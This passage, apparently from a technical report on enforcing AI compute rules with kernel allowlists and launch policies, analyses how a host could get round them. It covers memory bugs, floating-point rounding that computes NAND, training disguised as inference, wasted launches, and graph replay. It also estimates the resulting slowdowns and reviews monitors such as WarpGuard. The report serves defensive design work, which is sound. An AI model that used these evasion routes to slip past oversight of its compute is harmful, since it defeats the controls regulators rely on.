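A hypothetical kernel, StoreRow, copies two numbers into row i of a table with four rows, numbered 0 to 3. The host sets i as a launch argument. In this example, the allowlist contains only StoreRow, elementwise addition, and a GEMM that always multiplies by the same approved 2 × 2 matrix, W. If every kernel follows its specification and the arithmetic is exact, all compositions are linear, so no launch sequence can compute NAND.

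StoreRow should reject any i above 3, but its programmer forgot the check. Row i starts 2i cells from the start of the table, and the table occupies cells 0 to 7. W happens to be in cells 8 to 11, so a launch with i = 4 overwrites its top row, and one with i = 5 overwrites its bottom row. The memory is then in a weird state, because W contains only the approved numbers in every state the specification defines. GEMM still works correctly, but it now uses a matrix that the host chose.

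To build logic gates, the host represents each bit x as the column [1, x] and begins by writing [1, 0] to row 4. Each NAND then takes four launches:

1. StoreRow writes [0, −1] to row 5.
2. GEMM multiplies W by [1, a], which gives [1, −a].
3. StoreRow writes [1, −a] to row 5.
4. GEMM multiplies W by [1, b], which gives [1, 1 − ab].

The result has the same form as the inputs, so the host can use it in the next gate. Because one comparison is missing, the kernels on the list can be combined to compute any circuit, not just linear functions.

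Memory errors do the most damage to the most tightly restricted lists, so this error would add less to the example list, which can already express any circuit. An out-of-bounds write could still undo other restrictions, such as fixed weights or separate memory regions. On a list with a megakernel, it could change instructions that the guarantee processor had already checked.

### Data layouts that limit the damage

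Dullien wrote the same small program in two ways to see how much its design affects what an attacker can do by corrupting its memory. The program stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and returns a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers. The attacker may pause the program once, at any moment, and flip one bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

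One version keeps its entries in a linked list, where each entry contains the address of the next. The attacker can change one of these addresses to make the program mistake other data for a password, and eventually obtain someone else's secret. The other version searches an array from beginning to end. Dullien proved that flipping a bit in this version gives the attacker almost no advantage. An attacker who can't flip a bit could do just as well by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, which is very few compared with about 4 billion possible passwords.

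A corrupted number in the linked list can send later operations to the wrong place, but in the array it is only a wrong password or secret. For the same reason, kernels that read from consecutive memory are preferable to those that follow stored addresses. For example, a stray write to the table used by paged attention could redirect many later reads, while a stray write to an ordinary array of token data would only change some values.

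Dullien's proof covers a tiny program and a single flipped bit, and Dullien considers such proofs extremely difficult for complex systems. The attack on the linked list never made the program jump to the wrong place in its code, so control-flow integrity, a defence that only protects the path through the code, would have missed it.

### Comparing kernels with their specifications

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) defines weird machines by behaviour instead of states. It compares a program in its original programming language with the machine code compiled from it. An attack is an exploit if it makes the compiled program behave in a way that nothing written in the original language could. The weird machine is the set of all such behaviours.

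For an allowlist, the kernels' specifications take the place of the original program. Reviewers can compare the results that launch sequences can produce on the real chip with those possible if every kernel followed its specification. Any result possible only on the real chip belongs to the weird machine.

This definition also helps judge repairs. In one of Paykin and colleagues' examples, a program outputs a natural number, but its compiled version accepts any integer, so an attacker can make it output −1. Skipping the output when the number is negative is only a partial repair, because the original program always outputs something. Outputting 0 instead leaves no weird machine. For StoreRow, skipping is enough. If the kernel ignores any i above 3, such a launch changes nothing, and the host could get the same result by not launching it.

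Paykin and colleagues add that an attacker's real goal is to program attacks easily and efficiently, not to achieve Turing completeness. Reviewers who find an unintended write should therefore estimate how many launches each useful step would take, as they would for intended compositions.

### Rounding as an extra operation

A kernel can also depart from its specification without a memory error if the specification is an exact formula and the chip rounds its results. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network with three linear layers and nothing between them. In exact arithmetic, the three layers are equivalent to one. OpenAI trained the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using two methods.

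| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, which estimate this by trying variations of the weights | Over 99% | 96.7% |

The improvement came from underflow. In the 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number, m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. TensorFlow, the software that OpenAI used, replaced results smaller than m in magnitude with zero in every operation except matrix multiplication. The order of additions can therefore change the total. The sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m should be 1.9m. Adding the first two gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the total is m. Adding the last two gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m.

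OpenAI scaled the network's values down far enough for underflow to act as an activation function. Backpropagation couldn't use this effect, because the software calculates derivatives as if the layers were perfectly linear.

Ordinary rounding works too, without such tiny numbers. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the 16-bit format FP16 can represent only even numbers. Under the usual rule for ties, 2,049 rounds to 2,048. The host can use this to compute NAND with nothing but additions and a multiplication by a fixed number:

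| a + b | Add 2,048 | Subtract 2,048 | Multiply by −0.5 and add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,048 (rounded from 2,049) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,050 | 2 | 0 |

The host only needs to supply the constants and have an approved matrix that multiplies by −0.5. A list that passed the linearity proof could therefore express any circuit, even if none of its kernels had a bug in the usual sense.

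The proof fails because it combines successive multiplications into one, which is valid only if no rounding happens between them. Even if each rounding error is small, the proof still fails, because a few operations can magnify the error. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) gives the example (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1). The exact answer is 1, but if δ is so small that 1 + δ rounds to 1, the computer returns 0.

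*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. For inputs between −1 and 1, a network without any activation function can reproduce every function from floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers, provided that someone can choose its weights. The paper also proves that straight-line programs with only floating-point addition and multiplication can reproduce any floating-point program that takes finite inputs and halts. The proofs don't show that these networks and programs are small, and the results don't apply directly to a list that fixes the weights.

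Hwang and colleagues assumed that the computer adds numbers from left to right, but GPUs often use other orders. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders and Inexact Activation Implementations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any order, for networks with common activation functions such as ReLU and SiLU (also called Swish). Fixing the order of additions is therefore not enough to limit what a network can compute.

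Defining the rounding precisely is still useful. If a specification fixes the number format, the rounding rule, the treatment of underflow and the order of additions, reviewers can test what the chip will compute. To keep a list exactly linear, the designer could use integer arithmetic that wraps around at 2³², as a clock does at 12. The equation that rules out NAND then holds exactly, apart from multiples of 2³². It is no longer guaranteed to hold if any kernel clips large values or rescales and rounds its results.

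### Validating kernels before they run

Software can rule out many memory errors in advance. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built a system that lets programs that don't trust each other share a GPU. Its validator examines each kernel's machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It accepts a kernel only if it can establish that

- the kernel never uses a register before setting its value,
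- every memory access stays within a region where the kernel has permission for it, and
- the kernel starts at its proper entry point and only jumps to the beginnings of known blocks of code.

The validator checks a memory access by expressing the address as a formula and calculating its range. Mai and colleagues give the example of a kernel that fills an array with one value, using up to 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes four bytes, so the kernel can't write more than 131,072 bytes past the start of the array. The array's location isn't known in advance, so the developer adds a precondition that the array must start far enough before the end of the permitted region. Honeycomb checks the preconditions against the actual arguments at each launch.

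The validator can't determine the range of an address that depends on stored data, as in a table lookup, so the developer has to add a range check inside the kernel. It also rejects code that modifies itself or calculates where to jump. An interpreter kernel could still pass if it used an explicit branch for each opcode.

Most machine-learning kernels are regular enough to need few added checks. The kernels for BERT, a language model, contained 1,768 memory instructions and needed no added checks. A program for training GPT models contained 7,202 memory instructions and needed 44 checks. The preconditions took more work. BERT needed 181 and the training program needed 1,529, although a script could generate many of them.

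Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb with 23 applications on an AMD gaming GPU. Running times ranged from 0.89 to 1.27 times those of the standard software, partly because Honeycomb used a simpler driver that was faster for some applications. BERT ran 2% slower, and GPT training ran at the same speed. Honeycomb validates kernels once, when a program loads, and this took at most about 30 milliseconds per kernel.

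Honeycomb also added about 8 microseconds to each launch, almost all of it from intercepting the request rather than checking the arguments. If the delays didn't overlap with other work, they would add about 3 milliseconds per token for a model that needs 388 launches per token. The Llama-1B megakernel runs its whole model in less time than that.

Honeycomb's guarantee also applies to regions of memory rather than individual arrays. If StoreRow's table and W were in the same writable region, the kernel could pass validation and still overwrite W. The designer could prevent this by requiring, as a precondition, that i is at most 3, or by keeping W in a region that kernels can only read. The read-only region would also be a good place for a megakernel's instruction list.

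Memory safety can remove unintended programs, but it does not prevent intended compositions. A NAND built from ordinary GEMM launches never reads or writes outside its arrays, so the validator would not reject it. The validator also does not distinguish between running a model and training one. Mai and colleagues' GPT program fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter model using only validated kernels.

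## Testing whether a list for running models also permits training them

Mai and colleagues' GPT program could train a model because some of its kernels were included for training. The example list is a harder test because all eight of its kernels are meant for running models. It still permits training, and the slowdown is tiny compared with Loom's factor of 10¹⁰ because GEMM does most of the computation at full speed. That makes training the most important test for anyone who wants to use a list to enforce a treaty or a licence.

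### The gradients of one layer

Suppose a layer computes Y = XW, where each row of X is one token's vector and W is the weight matrix. The loss, L, is a single number that measures the model's error. The next layer passes back a matrix dY, which contains the rate at which L changes with each entry of Y. Training also requires the corresponding rates for W, to adjust the weights, and for X, to pass back to the previous layer.

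If the host raises the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount δ, output j of token t rises by Xₜᵢ·δ. The loss changes by δ times the sum of Xₜᵢ·dYₜⱼ over all tokens, and that sum is entry (i, j) of a matrix product. The same reasoning works for X. With ᵀ for a matrix whose rows and columns have changed places,

dW = Xᵀ·dY and dX = dY·Wᵀ.

Both are GEMMs. Gradient descent then replaces W with W − η·dW, where η is a small learning rate. The GEMM kernel computes αAB + βC, so one launch with A = Xᵀ, B = dY, C = W, α = −η and β = 1 calculates the gradient and updates the weights, unless another rule prevents the host from overwriting them.

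For example, a layer with weights 1 and −1 turns the tokens (1, 2) and (3, 1) into the outputs −1 and 2. If the targets are 0 and 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the loss is 1 and dY is (−1, 1).

| Step | Calculation | Result | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | XW | −1 and 2 | 4 |
| Weight gradient | Xᵀ·dY | 2 and −1 | 4 |
| Input gradient | dY·Wᵀ | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 4 |
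| Update with η = 0.1 | W − 0.1·dW | 0.8 and −0.9 | 2 |

With the new weights, the outputs are −1 and 1.5, and the loss falls to 0.625.

The backward pass takes twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, and this ratio holds for larger layers. With 4,096 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, each of the three matrix products (one forward and two backward) takes 1.37×10¹¹ operations, while the weight update takes only about 3×10⁷. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token counts two for each product. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small accelerators, finds the same ratio for convolution layers, with training needing about three times the arithmetic and memory traffic of inference.

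If the approved GEMM kernel has no flag for transposing an input, the host can use table lookup to copy a matrix in transposed order, treating each number as a separate row. This needs no arithmetic.

### Derivatives of the other kernels

Backpropagation works through a model's operations in reverse order, so the host needs a derivative for each kernel that the forward pass uses.

| Kernel | What the backward pass needs | How the example list supplies it |
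|---|---|---|
| GEMM | Xᵀ·dY and dY·Wᵀ | Exactly, with two GEMMs |
| Elementwise addition | The incoming gradient, for both inputs | Exactly, without arithmetic |
| Elementwise multiplication, z = xy | dz·y for x, and dz·x for y | Exactly, with two multiplications |
| SiLU | σ + SiLU(x)·(1 − σ), where σ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | Approximately, with two SiLU launches |
| RMS normalisation | 1/r, where r is the number that divides each row, and a row average | Built from normalisation, multiplication and GEMM |
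| Softmax attention | The attention weights, P | Exactly, after extra launches to obtain P |
| Table lookup | The sum of the gradients for each row of the table | Exactly, with a GEMM |
| Argmax | Nothing | Training compares the scores with the correct token instead |

The host can approximate the derivative of SiLU by the slope between two nearby points, [SiLU(x + h) − SiLU(x − h)] ÷ (2h). With h = 0.01 and 32-bit numbers, the error is about one part in 10,000, much less than the rounding error of bfloat16. The attention kernel can also compute the sigmoid σ(x) directly, because the softmax of x and 0 is σ(x) and 1 − σ(x). Someone training a new model could leave SiLU out, since elementwise multiplication already makes the network nonlinear.

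The normalisation kernel doesn't output r, but if the host appends a small constant c to a row, the kernel returns about c/r in that position. Multiplying by a column of ones with GEMM then gives the row sums.

Attention requires the most extra computation. The gradient for its scores, before the softmax, is P·(dP − s), where P is the matrix of attention weights, dP is the gradient for those weights, and s is the sum of P·dP along each row. The other steps are GEMMs. The kernel returns PV rather than P, but the host can obtain P by using an identity matrix as V. If V has room for only 128 columns, this takes eight launches for a text of 1,024 tokens and 32 for a text of 4,096, and each launch repeats the whole attention calculation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, these launches add about 9% to the operations of training at 1,024 tokens and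 about 130% at 4,096.

The backward pass of a table lookup normally needs a scatter kernel to add each token's gradient to the right row of the table. A GEMM can do this instead if the host represents each token as a row of zeros with a single 1. ANEForge's *Training on the ANE*, which documents open-source software for Apple's Neural Engine, describes this method. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the method adds about 2% to the operations for the same 8-billion-parameter model.

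The host can do the rest. To calculate the loss, it needs 256 kilobytes of scores per token, which take about 4 microseconds to cross the bus, while the accelerator takes about 120 microseconds to do its share of the work on each token. The host can also run the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the most common optimiser, uses square roots and division, but it needs only about a dozen operations per parameter for each batch, compared with the six million the accelerator performs for a batch of a million tokens. Muon, a newer optimiser that some developers use for large models, mostly uses matrix multiplications, so most of it could run on the accelerator too.

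### Training on inference-only hardware

Apple builds the Neural Engine into its phones, tablets and computers, and lets developers use it only through software that runs already trained models. Researchers have nevertheless trained models on it.

*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports training a 110-million-parameter transformer for 1,000 steps in 22.4 minutes on an M4 Max computer. The engine ran the forward pass and computed dX for the transformer layers. The CPU computed dW, about a third of the matrix arithmetic, and handled the loss, the Adam optimiser, the embedding lookup and the backward pass of the final layer. Each step took 1,345 milliseconds, including 494 milliseconds to load the updated weights into the engine. During the remaining time, the system performed 0.656 trillion operations per second, about 3.5% of the engine's measured peak of 19 trillion.

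The model learned very little. Its loss fell from 12.3 to either 8.9 or 9.6 (the paper gives both figures), while guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens would give 10.4. An earlier version of the system took about 85 minutes and reached 6.2. Kumaresan attributes the difference in loss to the order of the training examples, but it is large for a change that was only supposed to save time. The fast run is good evidence that the engine can carry out training steps but only weak evidence that it trains well.

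*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a study of the engine's architecture published in June 2026 and revised in October, provides stronger evidence. The study found that the engine has no operation for backward passes, but Bryngelson built the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser entirely from operations meant for inference. The weights were inputs to the program instead of constants, so they could change between steps. The gradients for matrix multiplication, elementwise multiplication and softmax matched the exact formulas to within 16-bit rounding, and those for SiLU and RMS normalisation matched numerical estimates equally well. After 300 training steps, a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 90.8% accuracy on an M1 chip and 90.7% on an M5.

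The engine was no faster than the CPU or GPU at this scale, because starting each program took longer than the arithmetic. In ANEForge, another small digit-recognition network took 0.93 seconds to train on the engine, 0.87 on the GPU and 1.40 on the CPU. ANEForge also trained a language model that predicts text one character at a time, using the same attention, normalisation and SiLU operations as the example list. On text it had not trained on, the model predicted about 65% of characters correctly, compared with about 20% for a simple baseline.

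These experiments show that leaving out backward operations is a poor way to prevent training. They don't prove that the eight kernels on the example list are enough for training, because the Neural Engine also supports operations such as square roots and exponentials.

In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on phones with Qualcomm chips whose neural processing units (NPUs) offer only an inference interface. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weight matrices fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices, called an adapter, to correct each one. The NPU multiplied by the fixed weights in both the forward and backward passes, and the CPU handled the adapters, the optimiser and the remaining operations. On one batch, this was 4.03 times as fast as an optimised CPU-only version.

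The phones could train adapters for a 4-billion-parameter model on 1.48 million tokens in about eight hours. On a film-tagging test, a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 59.0%. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained two adapters on a desktop GPU, which reached 59.0% and 58.0%.

A kernel allowlist would have blocked part of this system, because Zheng and colleagues wrote new kernels to compute dX from the weights already on the NPU, mainly to avoid storing a second, transposed copy. An evader with enough memory could store that copy and compute dX with the ordinary forward kernel.

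### Training with forward passes only

A designer could try to block backpropagation by removing the general GEMM kernel and approving only kernels that run an entire layer forwards. Training would still be possible with zeroth-order methods, which need only the loss. The trainer picks a random direction D for changing the weights W, then measures the loss at W + εD and W − εD for a small ε. Dividing the difference between the two losses by 2ε gives the slope of the loss along D. The host multiplies D by this slope to estimate the gradient.

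In the two-weight example above, the slope is 1 in the direction (1, 1) and 3 in the direction (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (2, −1), the same gradient that backpropagation produced.

It took two directions to find the gradient for two weights, and large models have billions of weights. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error in the gradient estimate when the loss is roughly linear over such small changes. For an m × n weight matrix and N random directions, the expected squared error is (mn + 1)/N times the squared size of the gradient. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore needs about 17 million directions just to make the typical error as small as the gradient. Training can make progress with much worse estimates because their errors partly cancel over many steps, but it needs more steps.

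Each step is almost indistinguishable from inference. In *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Li and Ding (2026) send the loss measurements to a standard model server as ordinary requests. They leave the main weights fixed and store the changes as thin matrices, in the same form as LoRA adapters. A training step on a 14-billion-parameter model took 92.99 milliseconds, compared with 91.93 for the same amount of inference. The server could also mix training and users' requests in one batch, and user throughput was within about 1.4% of what it was when the background work was an equivalent amount of inference. If a company's allowlist permits it to serve models with adapters, reviewers would see little sign of training in a log of kernels and shapes.

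The methods are less efficient than backpropagation, though by how much depends on the task. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared them on fine-tuning tasks with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Backpropagation needed 3.2 to 3.8 times less computation than zeroth-order and other forward-only methods at similar memory use, and its accuracy was 4.5 to 31.1% higher. In Zheng and colleagues' film-tagging test, the zeroth-order method MeZO reached 37.9% with the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 59.0% for backpropagation. Comparing computation alone therefore understates the disadvantage, because forward-only training may never reach the same accuracy.

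OpenAI trained its linear network with evolution strategies, which work in a similar way but score many randomly changed copies of the model at each step. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced a version called EGGROLL that runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. They used it to train a small language model from scratch in 8-bit integers, with about a million changed copies per step. The model reached a better loss than a transformer trained by backpropagation on equally large batches (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58), but took around 180 times as many GPU-hours to train. The two models had different designs, so 180 is only a rough guide to the slowdown. Larger models may fare worse, since the error in the gradient estimate grows with the number of weights.

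EGGROLL does much better at reinforcement learning, where backpropagation has less of an advantage because both approaches spend much of their time generating text. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, a standard backpropagation method, in the same time on the same hardware. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Both models were recurrent, which favours EGGROLL because it leaves more memory for changed copies. However, Sarkar and colleagues report results similar to GRPO's for ordinary transformers.

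The gap may also narrow. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that zeroth-order training is "underexplored, not underpowered" and attributes many of its apparent limits to how researchers have designed the methods. Kaya and Hashemi have since changed EGGROLL to test each random direction once instead of twice. In the same training time, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 14.1 percentage points.

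For now, forward-only training poses little threat to a limit on large training runs from scratch. With a 180-fold slowdown, the 290-day run described earlier would take 143 years on the same chips. But a company could use only the kernels and launches it needs for inference and still break a rule against all fine-tuning.

### Obstacles to backpropagation

Someone training a large model from scratch would therefore use backpropagation, and would face several practical obstacles if limited to the kernels on a list designed for inference.

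**Missing fused kernels.** Training software normally runs the backward pass with fused kernels, which combine several steps without writing intermediate results to memory. The example list lacks these kernels, so the 8-billion-parameter model would have to move roughly 75 extra megabytes per token for texts of 1,024 tokens, or 175 for texts of 4,096. At 3 terabytes per second, this adds 25 or 58 microseconds per token to the 124 or 136 or so that direct training takes. Including the extra attention launches, training would take about 1.3 times as long for the shorter texts and 2.7 times as long for the longer ones, but an evader could do most of the training on short texts. No one has published measurements of these slowdowns on a data-centre GPU, but Zheng and colleagues found an effect of similar size on a phone's CPU, where fusing operations made each step 1.44 times as fast.

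**Low precision.** Inference often uses 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Zheng and colleagues measured how much lower precision distorts the gradients of a 4-billion-parameter model. Compared with a 32-bit calculation, the error was 9.3% with 16-bit weights, 18.8% with 8-bit weights and 98% with 4-bit weights. Fine-tuning is still possible with 4-bit weights. Panchal and colleagues trained adapters on top of fixed 4-bit weights, and backpropagation gave the best accuracy in their comparison. The adapters can learn to correct the rounded model, so they don't need the original model's gradients.

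Training from scratch needs more precision, because small updates can disappear. In bfloat16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. ANEForge avoids this by default because it keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights on the host and updates them there. If the GEMM kernel accepts only 8-bit inputs, the host can split each 16-bit integer into two halves and combine four products, provided the kernel returns 32-bit results. Chips typically multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this would take about twice as long as multiplying the 16-bit numbers directly. A kernel that rounds its results to 8 bits would be a more serious obstacle, and there is no measurement of how much it would slow training.

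Gradients can also be too large or too small for 16-bit formats. Zheng and colleagues solved this by multiplying each row by a suitable power of two before the GEMM and dividing the result by it afterwards. This scaling causes no rounding error.

Limited memory constrains training more than inference. Inference can discard most intermediate results quickly, while training has to keep them for the backward pass (*MONET*, 2026). The usual remedy, checkpointing, stores only some of these results and recalculates the rest. This adds at most one more forward pass, or a third more operations. Developers often use checkpointing for direct training too, in which case it adds no slowdown relative to direct training. Adam also needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including weights and gradients, compared with 2 for 16-bit inference. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 128 gigabytes, more than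 one H100 has, but the host can divide this among several chips or keep part of it in its own memory. The phones that Zheng and colleagues used had only 16 gigabytes.

**Communication between chips.** Large training runs divide each batch among many chips, which then have to add up their gradients. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that data-centre training systems have special connections for such collective operations. The example list has no collective kernel, but the host can have the gradients copied between chips and added with elementwise addition. A list for very large models would probably include a collective kernel, because running a model across several chips also requires combining their results.

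If only the 128-gigabyte-per-second bus is available, each chip would spend about half a second per step exchanging gradients for the 8-billion-parameter model. With 32,000 tokens per chip, the arithmetic takes about four seconds, so the exchange adds 13% to the step time. With 4,000 tokens, the exchange doubles the step time. Much slower connections, like those Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips, would hinder backpropagation more but would hardly affect evolution strategies, in which the chips exchange only scores. A million scores take about 4 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the gradients.

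| Obstacle | Likely increase in running time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No fused backward kernels | 1.3 to 2.7 times | Estimated; no measurement on data-centre GPUs |
| Low-precision GEMM | 1 to 2 times, if results keep enough bits | Estimated; fine-tuning with 4-bit weights works |
| Limited memory | 1 to 1.33 times | Follows from the cost of checkpointing |
| Gradients sent over the ordinary bus | 1.1 to 2 times | Estimated for 8 billion parameters; no measurement under an allowlist |

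Multiplying these figures gives a total slowdown of about 1.4 at the low end and 14 at the high end. If these estimates hold for larger models, the 290-day run would take between 13 months and 11 years on the same 10,000 chips, or the evader could finish on time with 14,000 to 140,000 chips. The low end is more likely for a skilled evader, who can choose short texts, large batches and a model design that suits the approved kernels. Even the high end is far below the hosts' break-even slowdown of 400 and the factor of 1,000 that would work well for a treaty.

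## Restricting which launches may follow which

The estimate that training would take 1.4 to 14 times as long assumes the host can launch approved kernels in any order. A guarantee processor could also restrict the order. The table compares four levels of restriction for a host that still chooses the data, including the model's weights.

| Restriction | What stays computable | What the checker must verify | Legitimate work that breaks |
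|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | Any circuit, and training | Each kernel's hash | None |
| Permitted transitions | Almost the same | Hashes, and the current position in the policy | New model designs, until someone updates the policy |
| An approved graph, replayed freely | Any program that fits in memory, but slowly | Every kernel, shape, address and dependency, and any later change to them | Inputs of varying length, routing at run time, most research |
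| An approved graph, run a limited number of times without feedback | Functions that fit into one pass | All of that, plus the number of runs and the origin of each input | Text generation beyond one token |

### Permitted transitions

A finite-state policy specifies, for each of its states, which kernels may run next and which state each one leads to. The checker only has to store the current state. For the example list, the policy could require the twelve launches of a layer in order, then allow either a return to the first of them or a move to the final launches. A version that counts all 32 layers needs 388 states, one per launch, so its table is very small.

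A host that chooses shapes and addresses can get around this restriction, because it can make any launch harmless by giving it one number to process and a spare memory cell for the result. To run kernels in a forbidden order, the host goes through the permitted cycle, uses the launches it wants, and makes the others harmless. Five of the twelve launches in a layer are GEMMs, so a circuit of NAND gates needs 2.4 times as many launches as before.

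Wasted launches slow training even less. At 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 0.34 milliseconds, while a wasted launch takes about 1.3 microseconds. If the host used only one launch in twelve, the other eleven would add about 4% to the running time.

Reviewers can test a policy by drawing its states as dots and its permitted launches as arrows. If the arrows lead from one kernel to another and back, the host can run the two in any order and any number of times. The policy meaningfully restricts what the host can compute only if some kernel lies outside every loop, or if further rules fix the shapes and addresses.

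Most ordinary work can still run, because loops in the policy can allow any number of layers or tokens. But the policy needs maintenance. Software picks a GEMM kernel according to the matrix shapes, number format and library version (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*), so a policy has to treat many kernels as one class.

### WarpGuard

A policy can also come from the host program. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) joins the host program's control-flow graph to a separate graph for each kernel. In a control-flow graph, each node is a run of instructions without jumps, and each arrow is a jump the program may make. For each point where the host program launches a kernel, a launch policy lists the hashes of the permitted kernels and the permitted numbers of blocks and threads. This could detect a program that swaps one approved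 kernel for another, which a plain allowlist would miss.

WarpGuard also traces execution inside kernels. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together, so one 16-byte record can cover a whole warp. A verifier compares the records with the graph. In a test, it detected a known type of attack that made a kernel enter a function it should not have called.

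The test machine was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA robotics computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Eight image-processing networks ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when WarpGuard traced every run of instructions, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it traced only the start of each function. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate. That may be fair for a robot, since one network still handled about 105 images per second, but not for a data centre. Petrie and Aarne guess that an acceptable increase in cost is 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support.

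Most of the overhead comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code. *ShadowScope* (2025) reports an average overhead of only 4.6% for a design that builds its checks into the GPU, but the design would require new chips.

An allowlist may need only the launch policies, which take one record per launch instead of thousands or more. This part of WarpGuard is less finished. The prototype prints a summary of launches for someone to inspect by hand. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that the policies would catch swapped kernels, but they did not test this. The prototype identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast hash that doesn't protect against forgery. Its security also depends on the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software, all of which a data centre's owner can replace. Because the policies don't cover addresses or data, a user who can choose them through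 an approved host program could still make unwanted launches do useless work.

### Approving a whole graph

A stricter checker approves a complete compute graph, with every kernel, shape, address and dependency fixed, and lets the host only fill the inputs and replay the graph. CUDA graphs already work this way for speed. The checker has to inspect the uploaded graph and any later updates, because CUDA lets a host change the arguments of a recorded graph.

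The host can no longer waste launches or connect them into a circuit of its own. But if it controls the weights and can replay the graph on the graph's previous output, it can still run any program that fits in memory, as Loom showed.

The NAND gates built from the Llama-1B megakernel's instructions show how the two freedoms work together. Each layer computes one level of gates, so a 32-layer graph can compute a circuit 32 levels deep. The 32-bit adder described earlier has 68 levels, so it doesn't fit in one pass. The host can get another 32 levels by copying the last layer's output back to the input, loading the next part of the circuit as weights and replaying the graph. Three passes finish the addition, and more passes allow longer programs.

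Fixing the weights would stop this construction, though the chatbot that Schuurmans and colleagues tested could run any program with its original weights. If the host can change the weights, it can also use an approved graph for forward-only training, which replays the same graph with slightly different weights. Backpropagation would be much harder because an inference graph has no launches for it. The host would have to load gradients where the graph expects weights, and a whole pass might produce only one useful GEMM.

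Fixed graphs also exclude much legitimate work. Yadav and Zhao, in *Hybrid JIT–CUDA Graph Optimization for Low-Latency Large Language Model Inference*, used CUDA graphs to generate text with a 7-billion-parameter model. They needed a separate graph for each sequence length, so they recorded graphs for lengths 1 to 50 at the start and for longer lengths, up to 500, in the background. They kept random token selection and updates to the stored attention data outside the graphs, in code compiled at run time.

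If each length needs its own graph, approving every length up to 100,000 tokens would take 100,000 graphs. Rounding each length up to a power of two would reduce this to 18 but would waste some computation. Alternatively, a kernel could read the length from memory, but the length would then be a control that the graph's hash doesn't cover.

Replaying graphs doesn't have to slow a model down. For a 500-token prompt, Yadav and Zhao's system produced the first token in 18 milliseconds, compared with 49 for ordinary software. But for outputs of 350 tokens or more, its slowest tokens took longer than those of either system they compared it with.

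### Limited runs without feedback

The checker can stop a replayed graph from acting as a processor by limiting the number of runs and keeping the output of one run from entering another. Each run is then a circuit of fixed depth, whatever weights the host loads, and is too shallow for long sequential programs. This restriction is much better at preventing long computations than at protecting small secrets, because short programs still fit. For example, XOR, which returns 1 if two bits differ, takes three levels of NAND gates, so a single run could disguise a key by combining it with random bits that the thief supplied.

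Banning feedback also prevents ordinary text generation, because a 500-token reply uses the model's output as input 499 times. Most systems also keep attention data from earlier tokens, which is a second kind of feedback. Without feedback, a language model can still classify a text, measure how probable it is, turn it into a vector for a search engine, or produce one token per prompt.

A compromise would allow only the chosen token to be fed back into the model, up to a set number of tokens per request. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 17 bits per pass. Chatbots would work normally. They could still run programs, but at least 10¹⁰ times more slowly.

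The host can still get around any such rule by reading an answer, altering it and submitting it as a new prompt, which looks the same as a user continuing a conversation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a few seconds' delay on incoming data could hinder someone who splits a forbidden workload into parallel parts. The same delay would slow feedback through the host. At one second per pass, a program that needs a million passes would take about 12 days. The delay would slow forward-only training much less, because each step can process a large batch and already take several seconds.

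### Declaring the graph

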